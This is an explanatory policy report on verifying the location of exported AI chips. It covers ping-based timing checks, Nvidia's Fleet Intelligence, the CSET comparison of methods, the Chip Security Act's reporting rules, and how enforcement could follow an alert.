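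Calibration replaces the general speed limit with measurements of how each part of the network behaves. The landmarks send messages to one another and compare the delays with the known distances between them. The later IAPS outline follows a method by Sheng and colleagues (2024), which draws a curve that about 95% of the observed distances fall below. The verifier uses this curve to estimate the maximum distance for a given delay.

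This gives smaller and more useful areas than *T* × 200, but about one observation in twenty came from further away than the curve allows. A calibrated limit is therefore a statistical estimate, unlike the physical limit set by the speed of light. Internet routes also change, so the landmarks have to recalibrate regularly. The verifier can reduce errors by using several landmarks, repeating the measurements on other days, and comparing odd results with the route the messages took.

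A well-resourced holder may be able to distort the timing, so Brass and Aarne claim deterrence rather than certainty. They compare the system to a spam filter, which people find useful even though some spam gets through.

### How many landmarks, and how accurate

Researchers have located ordinary computers on the internet quite well by these methods. The IAPS outline cites two results in particular:

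| Study | Region | Landmarks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohls and Diaz (2022) | Europe | 80, from a network of 3,500 computers | Median error under 100 km |
| Sheng and colleagues (2024) | United States | 450 | Similar |

A median error under 100 kilometres means that half the estimates were within that distance of the true location, and the other half may have been further off. That accuracy would be enough for most export checks, which need to place a chip only to within tens to low hundreds of kilometres. Brass and Aarne also cite work by Ma and colleagues (2023) that achieved a median error under 10 kilometres but required excellent landmark coverage.

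Europe and the United States have dense, well-connected networks, though, so neither result shows how well the same number of landmarks would work in Southeast Asia, a more likely route for smuggled chips. IAPS accepts that accuracy in the permitted countries still needs testing. It is less concerned about accuracy in China, where internet filtering and network structure may distort the timings, because officials do not need to know where in China a chip is.

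Estimates of how many landmark servers a worldwide system would need vary widely. Brass and Aarne expected several dozen at most. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500, and AI Frontiers says that fewer than 500 could give good accuracy worldwide. Much of the gap probably arises because Brass and Aarne's figure is only for checking whether a chip is outside restricted countries, which takes far fewer servers than locating every chip in the world to within 100 kilometres.

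A landmark can show that a chip is outside restricted territory if the nearest such territory is further from the landmark than *D*. Australia is thousands of kilometres from China, so even a slow reply to a server there is enough to clear a chip, and a few landmarks can serve the whole country. Gdańsk in Poland is only about 100 kilometres from Kaliningrad, a detached part of Russia. A landmark in Gdańsk could clear a chip there only if the one-way time was under half a millisecond, which is hard to achieve when the reply has to pass through a data centre's own equipment. Brass and Aarne would use several landmarks for each distant continent and about one for each major city or subregion in East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia.

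If a chip has replied to the same server in 3 milliseconds for a year and then starts to take 12, someone may have moved it. The operator may equally have changed its internet provider, so the verifier would have to ask what happened.

The low precision helps protect honest operators' privacy. Tao Burga, a technology fellow at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, told AI Frontiers that a check would reveal neither what a customer does with a chip nor "where exactly the chip is". A company might accept a check that places its chips in Malaysia but object to a GPS receiver that gives the address of its building.

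### Tests on AI chips

The published accuracy figures come from other computers, and there is much less evidence on AI chips themselves. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU that predates the current Blackwell generation. The landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, so the demonstration needed no purpose-built network. The demonstration shows that an H100 can prove its identity and answer a timed check, but Transformer gives no error figures. A demonstration by cooperative people also cannot show how often the check would fail in thousands of data centres or how well it would work against a dishonest operator.

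Nvidia's own software, Fleet Intelligence, has reached far more chips. In December 2025, when Nvidia was still demonstrating it privately, the report carried by The Standard said the software could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia presented it as a monitoring tool, and Tom's Hardware noted that the company had not formally confirmed that the software could physically locate a chip.

The program estimates location from network delays, not GPS. The Decoder, summarising the Reuters report, says its accuracy is comparable to that of other internet-based services, which is vague, since those range from finding the right street to finding the right country. It also says the program measures the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The news reports do not make clear whether the servers or the program on the operator's machine does the timing. Timing by the servers would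 be a measurement from outside, while timing by the program would be closer to a GPS report, because the verifier would have to rely on a number produced on equipment that the monitored party controls.

Nvidia is now much more open about the software's purpose. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out GPU capacity) outside the United States. It said customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites a Bloomberg report that the wider compliance plan departs from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

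Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a substantial trial for this field, though well below the estimated 450,000 chips that smugglers moved to China in 2024 and 2025. The fleet is also unrepresentative, because until the November announcement every operator in it had chosen to install the program.

The new rule should bring in some less willing operators, but a company that buys servers for its own use, or claims to, is not a neocloud. Nvidia says it will also keep checking customer sites after shipment. It has not released accuracy figures for the software or the share of chips that fail the check despite being at their declared location. A regulator would need those figures most.

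Some customers want the software because it could help get sales approved. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia. Sales to Malaysia now require a licence, and Rudometkin said the company would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approved. The program is free and open source, so companies can install it at little cost and outside experts can inspect its code.

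### Whether a mandate is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body for American chipmakers including Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November, Bill Foster, the congressman and former chip designer who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this".

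Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) both relay the interview. Foster said Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Foster also had not asked why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily. The only source for the story is therefore a politician who wants the bill to pass. The association represents companies that would have to pay for compliance and might lose foreign customers.

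Even if Foster's account is accurate, a company could be confident of complying with the bill without having an accurate way to locate chips, because the bill would also accept inspections and company attestations. "We can do this" might also mean only that the engineers can write the software, which few people dispute. According to AI Frontiers, Nvidia had already acknowledged in 2025 that it was technically feasible to develop a system that transmits limited data, including location.

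Researchers were publishing methods for locating internet computers by delay more than twenty years ago, though a legal duty to use such methods on AI chips would be new. The association's word "untested" was too strong by March 2026, given the H100 demonstration and Nvidia's own program. It is fair if it means that nobody has published results from a large and varied group of AI chips, some of them held by dishonest parties. In July 2025 the association and other industry bodies had asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before it legislated, a more reasonable request than the later wording suggests.

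Of the association's claims, "potentially infeasible" has held up least well. Eight months after the association used the phrase, its best-known member, Nvidia, decided to require location software for a class of foreign customers. Nvidia is unlikely to have done so if it thought the basic technique could not work. It is still uncertain how well the technique works, especially near borders, on poor networks and with operators who don't want it to work.

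When MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia in October whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, the company did not answer directly. It replied that governments and the media had found only insignificant diversion, "a drop in the bucket" beside China's own computing capacity, according to Bot Mutiny. The amount of diversion affects whether tracking is worthwhile but not whether it is possible.

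### CSET's comparison of methods

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen made the broadest comparison so far in a study for CSET, published in September 2026. They judged each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and included inspections and inventory software as well as the three ways of measuring location from a distance.

| Method | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|
| Timed replies (ping-based) | Yes |
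| Physical inspection | Yes |
| GPS | No |
| Inference from networks | No |
| Mail-in inspection | No |
| Video inspection | No |
| Inventory management tools | No |

Feldgoise told Tavenner that all the methods that failed fell short on security, and that some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. This fits the case of GPS, which is far more accurate than timed replies but depends on signals that the holder can influence. A regulator would therefore be wrong to choose a method on accuracy alone.

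Timed replies and physical inspections meet the criteria in different ways. A server can time replies from thousands of chips every day, but this shows only how far away each chip might be. An inspector can examine a particular machine in person but cannot visit every data centre often. CSET recommends combining the two, with inspections to follow up leads. It also warns that location checks have serious shortcomings that have had too little attention, so it endorses timed replies only as the best of the remote methods and good enough to use.

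Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software began as an inventory tool, a type of system that fails in CSET's comparison. It would presumably have to qualify as a ping-based system instead, so it matters which end times the pings and whether outsiders can check the result.

CSET proposes that BIS first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, so that industry can develop and test its own systems. BIS could then require the best of them or keep the flexible rule. This trial period could supply the figures missing from the argument between Foster and the chip industry if companies had to report both how many suspicious chips they found and how many chips failed the check despite being where they should be.

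## Who receives the reports and who runs the system

Even an accurate measurement is useful only if the result reaches someone the holder does not control. In the New Haven case that Ayres described, the car's owner had staged the theft, and the fraud was discovered because the LoJack signal went to the police. If it had gone only to the owner's phone, nobody would have followed it. An operator that diverts its own chips is in the same position as that owner, so it can't be the only one receiving the location reports.

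The verifier has so far appeared as a single party, but its work divides into four roles that different organisations can fill:

- *Running the infrastructure* means operating the landmark servers and the computers that collect their results.
- *Knowing the intended location* means keeping the chip registry up to date, so that there is something to compare a measurement with.
- *Receiving alerts* means learning that a chip has failed a check or gone silent, and deciding whether to ask about it.
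- *Acting* means investigating, inspecting and, if necessary, imposing penalties.

A failure in one role can waste the work done in the others. If the registry still lists Japan for a chip that its owner has properly moved to Australia, the system will raise a false alarm even if the chip's replies are timed perfectly. A correct alarm may lead to no action if alerts go only to a company that would prefer not to see them.

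### How vehicle recovery divides the work

LoJack ran the American radio system jointly with public bodies. A unit did not transmit until police had entered a theft report, so the company could not track a customer's car on its own.

GPS trackers have moved much of this work to the company, which receives the car's position before the police do.

| Role | LoJack radio system, US | Current GPS trackers |
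|---|---|---|
| Running the infrastructure | Public safety bodies, police and LoJack | Tracking company and mobile network |
| Knowing where the car should be | Owner | Owner |
| Receiving the car's position | Police | Tracking company, then police |
| Acting | Police | Police |

In Mexico, the company that ran LoJack shared control of the system with the local police instead of leaving it to them, probably because it did not want recoveries to depend on the honesty and effort of every local force. An officer working with thieves could ignore a signal that only the police received, but would find that harder if the company was watching too. The company still needed the police to make arrests.

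A chip verifier could copy this arrangement by sending each alert to two organisations with different interests. The arrangement in the second row of the table would be harder to copy, because a motorist knows where the car should be and wants it back, whereas the owner of a diverted chip may be the person least likely to report that it has moved.

### Five candidates for the job

Any of five parties could receive the reports on an exported chip. Each has an interest that might distort its judgement, and each loses something when the chip changes hands.

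| Party | Conflict of interest | After a resale |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Would be reporting its own violation | The seller no longer has the chip, and the buyer may have promised nothing |
| Exporter | Earns money from the sale and could lose its licence | May have no contract with the new owner |
| Chipmaker | Wants to keep selling to the same customers | Can recognise the chip by its device key but may not know who has it |
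| BIS | May have approved the export | Can demand notice, but has to rely on someone to give it |
| Certified third party | Depends on whoever pays and certifies it | Can go on checking the chip if someone updates the registry |

Relying on the holder is sometimes reasonable. A large American cloud company that runs its own chips in its own building abroad has little to gain from diverting them and a lot to lose. Relying on the holder fails when the holder is a shell company, or when an honest operator sells old servers to a buyer it knows little about.

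The exporter knows the first buyer and has a licence that BIS can withdraw. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), an early draft of the Chip Security Act, would therefore have required a licence holder to report promptly if it obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. But an exporter that never asks where its chips are will rarely obtain such information. In the Super Micro case, the manufacturer's compliance staff did ask, but prosecutors say one of its co-founders was deceiving them.

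The chipmaker is better placed to follow a chip through several sales, because the device key stays the same when the chip changes owners. Nvidia already runs much of the necessary equipment for its Fleet Intelligence software. It will require cloud providers outside the United States to use the software but gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

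Nvidia also announced a new head of compliance, who will report to the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the board, as Stanciuc reported. The new head can go to the board if Huang is unwilling to act, but Huang and the board are also responsible for sales. In October, Nvidia described the known diversion as insignificant. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. Both statements can be true, but Nvidia should not be the only one measuring smuggling, because it benefits when the problem looks small.

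BIS doesn't sell chips, and it is the only one of the five that can enforce export law. Its main problem is capacity. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025, and says the agency can't keep up with diversion on that scale. BIS also has a conflict of interest, since proof of diversion may show that it approved an export it should have refused. Foreign customers might also object to their machines reporting directly to the US government.

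A certified third-party firm would have no chips to sell and no licensing decisions to defend. But if chipmakers chose the firm and paid its fees, it would have a reason to keep them happy, as an auditor does with the company it audits. BIS could reduce that pressure by choosing the firm and setting the fees itself.

Resale is the hardest case for all five to handle, because errors accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that each seller passes on the correct details nine times in ten. The record is then right 90% of the time after one sale, but only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73% of the time after three. Each new seller is also further from the exporter that made the original promises.

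### One body to answer for each chip

CSET proposes to handle resale by making a single body responsible for each chip. That body would have to know where the chip is meant to be, verify that it is there, and report when it is somewhere else, even after several resales. The body could be BIS, the company that designed the chip, or a trusted third party. Because these duties would stay with that body, it would matter less if a reseller failed to pass on a duty to the next buyer.

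CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run both the landmark servers and the reporting servers, so that nobody with a stake in the result controls the measurement. If the chipmaker were the responsible body, for example, it would know where its chips were meant to be, but the third party would check where they actually were.

This division is sensible, and it resembles the American radio system more than a modern GPS service. But the responsible body still has to learn of each resale from someone, and CSET's proposal doesn't specify how it will.

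The trial period that CSET suggests could also make a central system harder to set up. If every chipmaker built its own system during the trial, each might resist handing it over to a third party afterwards. Nvidia, which already has Fleet Intelligence, would have the most to hand over.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Bill Foster and other Democrats joined them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0. Bloomberg Law reported a voice vote that evening, which may have been an earlier step in the same meeting. Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help and from industry feedback, according to the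 committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

The text has changed several times. The most recent published version is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered on 28 June as an addition to the House version of the annual defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department this timetable:

| Time after enactment | What the department must do |
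|---|---|
| Immediately | Begin assessing possible mechanisms and their costs |
| 210 days | Tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish proposed regulations |
| 1 year | Issue a final rule and require a mechanism for covered exports |
| 2 years, then yearly for three more | Assess whether stronger mechanisms are needed |

After each later assessment, the department could choose to require stronger mechanisms within two years. The first deadline for basic mechanisms was originally 180 days, but the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) changes it to one year.

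The requirement would cover AI chips for data centres, and computers containing them, when someone exports them, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. It could therefore cover a resale from one Malaysian company to another. Ordinary central processors and most network switches would be exempt, and the requirement would not apply to chips inside the United States.

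A "chip security mechanism" need not be a tracker. The June text lists four possibilities:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for
- ping-based checks using a trusted landmark server
- any other mechanism that can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

The department could ask for different mechanisms from different regions or companies, depending on the risk of diversion. For example, it could accept a yearly count from a trusted cloud company but demand timed checks from a new buyer in a smuggling hub.

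Attestations are the option closest to letting holders report on themselves. An American company or its subsidiary could make them only if it kept continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The June text also lets the department accept attestations from any other company it considers reliable, but does not specify whether the same conditions would apply. A foreign operator with good connections might therefore face easier conditions than an American one.

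The duty to report has become weaker as the bill has moved through Congress:

| | August 2025 draft | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional for the department to include |
| Who reports | Licence holder | For the rule to settle | For the rule to settle |
| What triggers a report | Wrong place, wrong user or tampering | No confirmation that the chip has stayed out of a destination of concern, or tampering | Same as March |

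The March version of the bill, in the passage Rehman quoted, required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS about failed checks and tampering. The June version says only that the rule "may include" one. The department could therefore require a security mechanism for every exported chip without requiring anyone to tell BIS when one raised an alarm. The company running the mechanism might then receive an alert and not pass it on, which would defeat much of the bill's purpose. Replacing "may" with "must" would fix this.

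The June text would also miss some diversions that the August draft covered. A "destination of concern" is a country under a US arms embargo or another country that the department names. If an operator in Malaysia passed chips to a forbidden user in the same city, the checks could correctly show that the chips had not gone to a destination of concern. The department could still demand information from anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or transferring a chip. It could also record each chip's user, but it would not have to.

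Under Huizenga's June text, nothing in the section may be construed to "direct" the department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (making a chip stop working outside a permitted area). The same applies to location mechanisms that need physical changes to the hardware. The department would have no duty to require these mechanisms, but the clause does not forbid it from doing so. A court might well take the clause as a sign that Congress did not want them. The words "may not require" would give a firmer assurance.

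The Chip Security Act's progress through Congress now depends on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence law, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, the Senate planned to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills in a package of amendments to its version of the defence bill, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news report posted by the senator's office. The report noted significant opposition to all three from the technology industry. By October, the House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate version was still the one its Armed Services Committee had approved, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

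House and Senate leaders have since agreed to add the three bills to the final package. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chairman, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. On 4 December the final text was still to come, and neither chamber had voted on it. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so the bill still seems to allow alternatives to pinging. The duty to report is more important, but it is less clear whether the bill still includes it.

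### Reporting, collecting and disabling

A tracker can have three different powers. It can report a chip's location, collect other data such as how hard the chip is working, and let someone disable the chip remotely. Arguments about trust often fail to distinguish these powers. Vehicle trackers vary in the same way, since some services only locate a vehicle while others can also stop its engine from starting.

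A location check needs only a signed answer to a random number, and it does not let the verifier run programs on the chip or read its memory. A disabling function has to accept commands from outside, and the chip cannot check whether the sender of a correctly authorised command ought to have that authority. The power to disable chips is therefore much more dangerous than the power to check their location.

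Nvidia's best-known objection concerns this danger. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Reber argued that any backdoor, a hidden way around a system's normal protections, would sooner or later help hackers and hostile governments. He also argued that a kill switch would create a single point of failure in hardware that hospitals, banks and other essential services depend on. He accepted optional software that the user controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone.

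The argument against kill switches is strong, but it does not apply to a publicly known location check in software, because such a check is not hidden and cannot stop a chip. Reber's exception for user-controlled software fits Nvidia's practice less well than it did in 2025. A cloud provider that Nvidia requires to install Fleet Intelligence does not have the choice that a phone owner has.

The Chinese government raised the same fear. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and nobody has published evidence that the H20 contained one.

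The episode suggests that even a proposed tracking law can somewhat reduce trust in a seller. How much is harder to say, because the Chinese government has other reasons to cast doubt on American chips. It wants Chinese companies to buy domestic ones, and it objects to the wider American controls, which it called a threat to global supply chains when the Senate moved to add the three chip bills to the defence package in July 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It was never likely to approve of a tracking system designed to catch diversion to China. The reaction of buyers in places such as Malaysia, Japan and the Gulf states matters more for American sales.

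Those buyers have more reason to worry about the second power. Fleet Intelligence uses server telemetry (data that machines send about their own operation) as well as network delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Telemetry is useful to customers who monitor their own chips, but it might also show a foreign company or government when a business was expanding or running an unusually large job.

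An export check does not need most of this. Voltgrid News cites a CSET estimate that ping-based checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, so the location report would reveal little that a competitor could use. A verifier could address much of the surveillance objection by using a separate program that sends only the signed reply. The June text would have the Commerce Department explain how its rules would work in countries with their own privacy and data-storage laws, but it does not limit what else a mechanism may collect.

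Critics add that the threat of tracking will send customers to foreign suppliers. Supporters reply that verification could increase sales by making governments more willing to approve them. In June 2026, a group of companies signed a letter that backed the bill and rejected the claim about lost sales. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* covers the letter and reports supporters' argument that the United States could then sell sensitive chips to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia without fearing that they would go on to China. Under the June text, the department could recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms in its report to Congress, but it would not have to.

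Neither side has produced figures on how many sales a tracking rule would gain or lose. The effect probably depends on whether buyers can already get chips freely. Those who can have nothing to gain from a location check, while those waiting for a licence may gladly accept one. As a safeguard for the first case, the June text would let the department waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and harmed national security interests, and if the department's other powers could not deal with competition from untracked foreign chips. The department would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

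Supporters also point to the clause on kill switches. Critics can answer that a disabling function would be easier to add once every chip could report its location. That concern has some basis. The licensing bill that Foster plans would require an advanced GPU's licence to be verified before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America, so a failed check would become a reason for a chip not to work. The best reply is to judge each power separately and write the limits into law, because assurances about today's software do not bind a later Congress or a later version of the program.

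### When the tracking service is the target

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises the remaining objection, that compulsory location verification could introduce security weaknesses into the systems the chips run, in the United States and in allied countries. A small program that only signs replies should add only modest risk on the chip, although any added code can contain mistakes. The central service that collects the reports is a bigger worry, and vehicle tracking has already provided an example.

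In January 2023, the security researcher Sam Curry and colleagues disclosed flaws in the systems of Spireon, an American vehicle-tracking company whose brands included LoJack. They had gained administrator access to a service that covered about 15.5 million vehicles. An intruder with that access could have located vehicles and sent commands to some of them, including commands to stop them from starting. The customers included police and ambulance services. Spireon said it had promptly made the necessary fixes after hearing from the researchers.

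None of this required anyone to find or open a tracker, so hiding the units well and building them strongly gave no protection against it. An intruder at the centre could reach every vehicle the company served, not just the one car a thief gains by defeating its tracker.

A central service for AI chips would attract more capable intruders than car thieves. A list of which companies have the most advanced chips, and roughly where, would interest foreign intelligence agencies as well as criminals. Smugglers who gained access could change a registry entry or suppress an alert instead of tampering with the chips. The service would need records that nobody can alter unnoticed, and sending alerts to a second recipient would help, as it did in Mexico.

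The Spireon case also shows why the three powers should be kept separate. An intruder could threaten to immobilise vehicles only because the company's staff could immobilise them. If a chip-tracking service could only measure how long chips take to reply and store the results, an intruder might expose locations or corrupt the records, but could not shut down a data centre.

Dividing the information between organizations would limit the damage further. The landmark servers need a chip's public key and network address but not its owner's name or purchase price, and the chip registry can record owners' names without keeping a daily history of measurements. CSET's plan allows for this split, because the body that knows each chip's intended location can be separate from the third party that runs the servers. If BIS instead certified one firm to do both jobs, that firm would hold a nearly complete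 map of the world's exported AI chips.

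## What can be done after an alert

A tracker can help to *locate* a device, *recover* it, *punish* whoever took or moved it, and *deter* other people from trying. Locating a stolen car usually leads quickly to the other three, because police who follow the signal can seize the car and may arrest the driver. But a verifier who locates a diverted AI chip may never achieve any of them.

### How often police get the car back

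LoJack has long advertised that police recover more than 90% of stolen cars fitted with its units. In a 1998 study of American cities, Ayres and Levitt gave a rate of 95%, compared with about 60% for stolen cars without LoJack. On those numbers, police would recover 60 of every 100 stolen cars without trackers, and trackers would help them recover another 35. The comparison is not controlled, since people who pay for a tracker may own different cars and report thefts sooner. Both LoJack recovery rates date from when the system used radio, and police usually finished tracking within hours and in their own area.

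A case from 2026 is closer to buying chips through a front company. *Double Identity Theft Fraud Leads to Cross-Border Recovery with LoJack GPS* (Brown, 2026), published on LoJack's website, is the company's account of its own success. Criminals used stolen identities to buy two new vehicles, a Toyota RAV4 and a Dodge Ram pickup, from a Florida dealership in separate transactions. The dealership discovered the fraud nearly a month later. Both vehicles already had LoJack GPS units, and when investigators activated them, the signals came from different parts of Matamoros, a Mexican city on the Texas border.

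LoJack's police liaison team contacted a California Highway Patrol unit that works with Mexico. Detectives from that unit planned the recoveries with the Matamoros authorities. Both vehicles were recovered in separate operations and were in secure storage awaiting return to the United States when Brown wrote. Brown mentions no arrests.

The sale looked ordinary, as a sale to a front company would, so for almost a month nobody had a reason to check where the vehicles were. Regular check-ins could have shown them leaving the country. But the dealership had a strong reason to call the police once it knew, because it had lost two vehicles, whereas a chip seller whose customer diverts the goods has normally been paid and lost nothing. The Mexican authorities were also willing to help.

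### Why a diverted chip usually stays where it is

American officers can't seize property in China, and the Chinese government, which opposes the export controls, has no reason to do it for them. Enforcement is a problem even when Washington has approved the sale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concludes that controls on licensed exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China will depend on credible audits in a country where US leverage is "inherently limited". A timed reply is also too imprecise to identify a particular building.

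Seizure is more realistic in a third country such as Malaysia or Thailand, if the local authorities have the legal power and the alert comes in time. The alert will often come too late, because timed checks can't reveal a diversion in transit. The first sign may be a missed check-in after the chips have reached the buyer in China.

The delay changes the smuggler's calculation. In Gonzalez-Navarro's formula for car thieves, *B*(1 − *P*) − *J* × *P* ≥ *C*, a thief whom police catch loses the price *B* as well as going to jail. A smuggler who has already delivered the chips keeps the price, unless a court takes it away, so the condition becomes

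*B* − *J* × *P* ≥ *C*.

Suppose the price *B* and the harm of jail *J* are each worth 100, and the chance of being caught *P* is 0.3. Before subtracting the cost of the crime, *C*, the thief can expect to gain 70 − 30 = 40 and the smuggler 100 − 30 = 70. Reducing the smuggler's expected gain to 40 would require doubling the punishment to 200. Recovery helps deter car thieves, but without it for chips, the penalties have to be higher to deter smugglers as much.

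### Five responses

A verifier can still do several things without having the chip. How well each works depends largely on how much the holder fears discovery, so the table covers the three classes of adversary separately.

| Response | Minimally adversarial | Covertly adversarial | Openly adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question the exporter | Strong effect | Some, if it depends on that exporter | Little |
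| Inspect the declared site | Strong effect | Strong, if the visit is hard to stage | None, if inspectors cannot enter |
| Prosecute intermediaries | Strong effect | Strong, if police can arrest them | Only on its suppliers |
| Refuse further licences | Strong effect | Strong, until it finds a new front company | Only on its suppliers |
| Stop supply and support | Strong effect | Some, if other sellers also stop | Slow |

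The easiest step is to question the exporter. Under current rules, according to Avellar, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the chips. But warning signs create a duty to ask, and a company may not protect itself by avoiding the facts. If BIS passed an alert on to the exporter, that would be a very clear warning sign, and the exporter would find it hard to claim ignorance if it then sold more chips to the same buyer.

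An inspection can establish whether the listed machines are in the room, which a timed reply can't, but inspectors have to be alert to deception. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say that, in addition to the use of replica servers, one of the accused posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar would have inspectors check the credentials of everyone who accompanies them, confirm that the machines work and examine the labels for tampering. A signed reply from a chip that is switched on would be stronger evidence than a serial number.

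BIS could also ask the operator to bring chips to the inspector. Avellar describes random return requests, in which an operator would have 24 to 48 hours to ship specified chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If an operator has diverted a fraction *f* of its chips and BIS requests *n* at random, the chance that at least one of those requested is missing is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, the same formula as for chop shops. If a tenth of the chips were gone, 5 requests would have a 41% chance of including a missing chip, and 20 requests would have an 88% chance. Embassy staff would need secure storage and enough training to recognise a replica. The scheme would also need a chip registry, and nobody has tried it for export controls.

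CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) says China's long history of smuggling American technology has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. That may be changing, as CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) finds that penalties for export violations are rising and that pending legislation could raise fines further.

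American export law also applies to foreign resellers. BIS can fine them without another government's help, but a criminal trial requires an arrest and usually extradition. Prosecution is therefore a serious threat to a broker who travels or keeps money abroad, but a weak one to somebody who stays in China. A location alert wouldn't prove who moved the chips, so prosecutors would still need messages, payments and shipping records. The secret trackers in server shipments are better suited to building a criminal case.

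Refusing a licence works only where the buyer needs one. McGuire (2026) reports in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that American officials and journalists have linked to diversion, bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips without a licence. It did not need one because on paper it was not a Chinese company. The November rule now requires licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, so BIS can refuse to license sales to buyers there.

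BIS could also make a buyer's next order depend on evidence about the last one. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* cites a 2025 scheme that required approved buyers to be able to show that their chips had not left the destination country, and named delay-based checks as one way to do so. The scheme was part of a wider framework that BIS rescinded in May of that year. Making orders conditional in this way suits covertly adversarial buyers, because what they want most is more chips, but it has no effect on a company set up to place a single order.

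The Megaspeed case also shows that one supplier can do little alone. Nvidia reportedly put the company on its internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Huang said at the Senate hearing in December that he could not be held accountable for whom his customers sold to. Refusing to supply a company would work better if every distributor and server builder had to follow the same list.

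Withdrawing repairs would hurt a smuggler only slowly. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 data-centre GPUs in which about 0.45% a year needed physical replacement. At that rate, a smuggler with 10,000 diverted chips would lose about 45 in the first year.

### Limiting or disabling the chip

All five responses leave the diverted chip running, but an automatic penalty would disable a chip whose location was unverified. IAPS compares this "region locking" to printer cartridges that work only in printers from the same part of the world. A milder version would slow the chip's data exchange with its neighbours until the owner explained why the location was unverified. The chip could still do small jobs but would be much less useful for training a large model, which takes many chips working together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the prospect of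 chips being switched off would discourage diversion.

The holder of a chip can block a switch-off command by disconnecting the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes offline licensing, which avoids this problem. The operator receives a cryptographic key that unlocks a fixed amount of computation. Once the chip has used that allowance, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until the operator obtains another key. A disconnected chip still uses up its allowance. The limit is measured in computation rather than time, so it does not depend on a clock.

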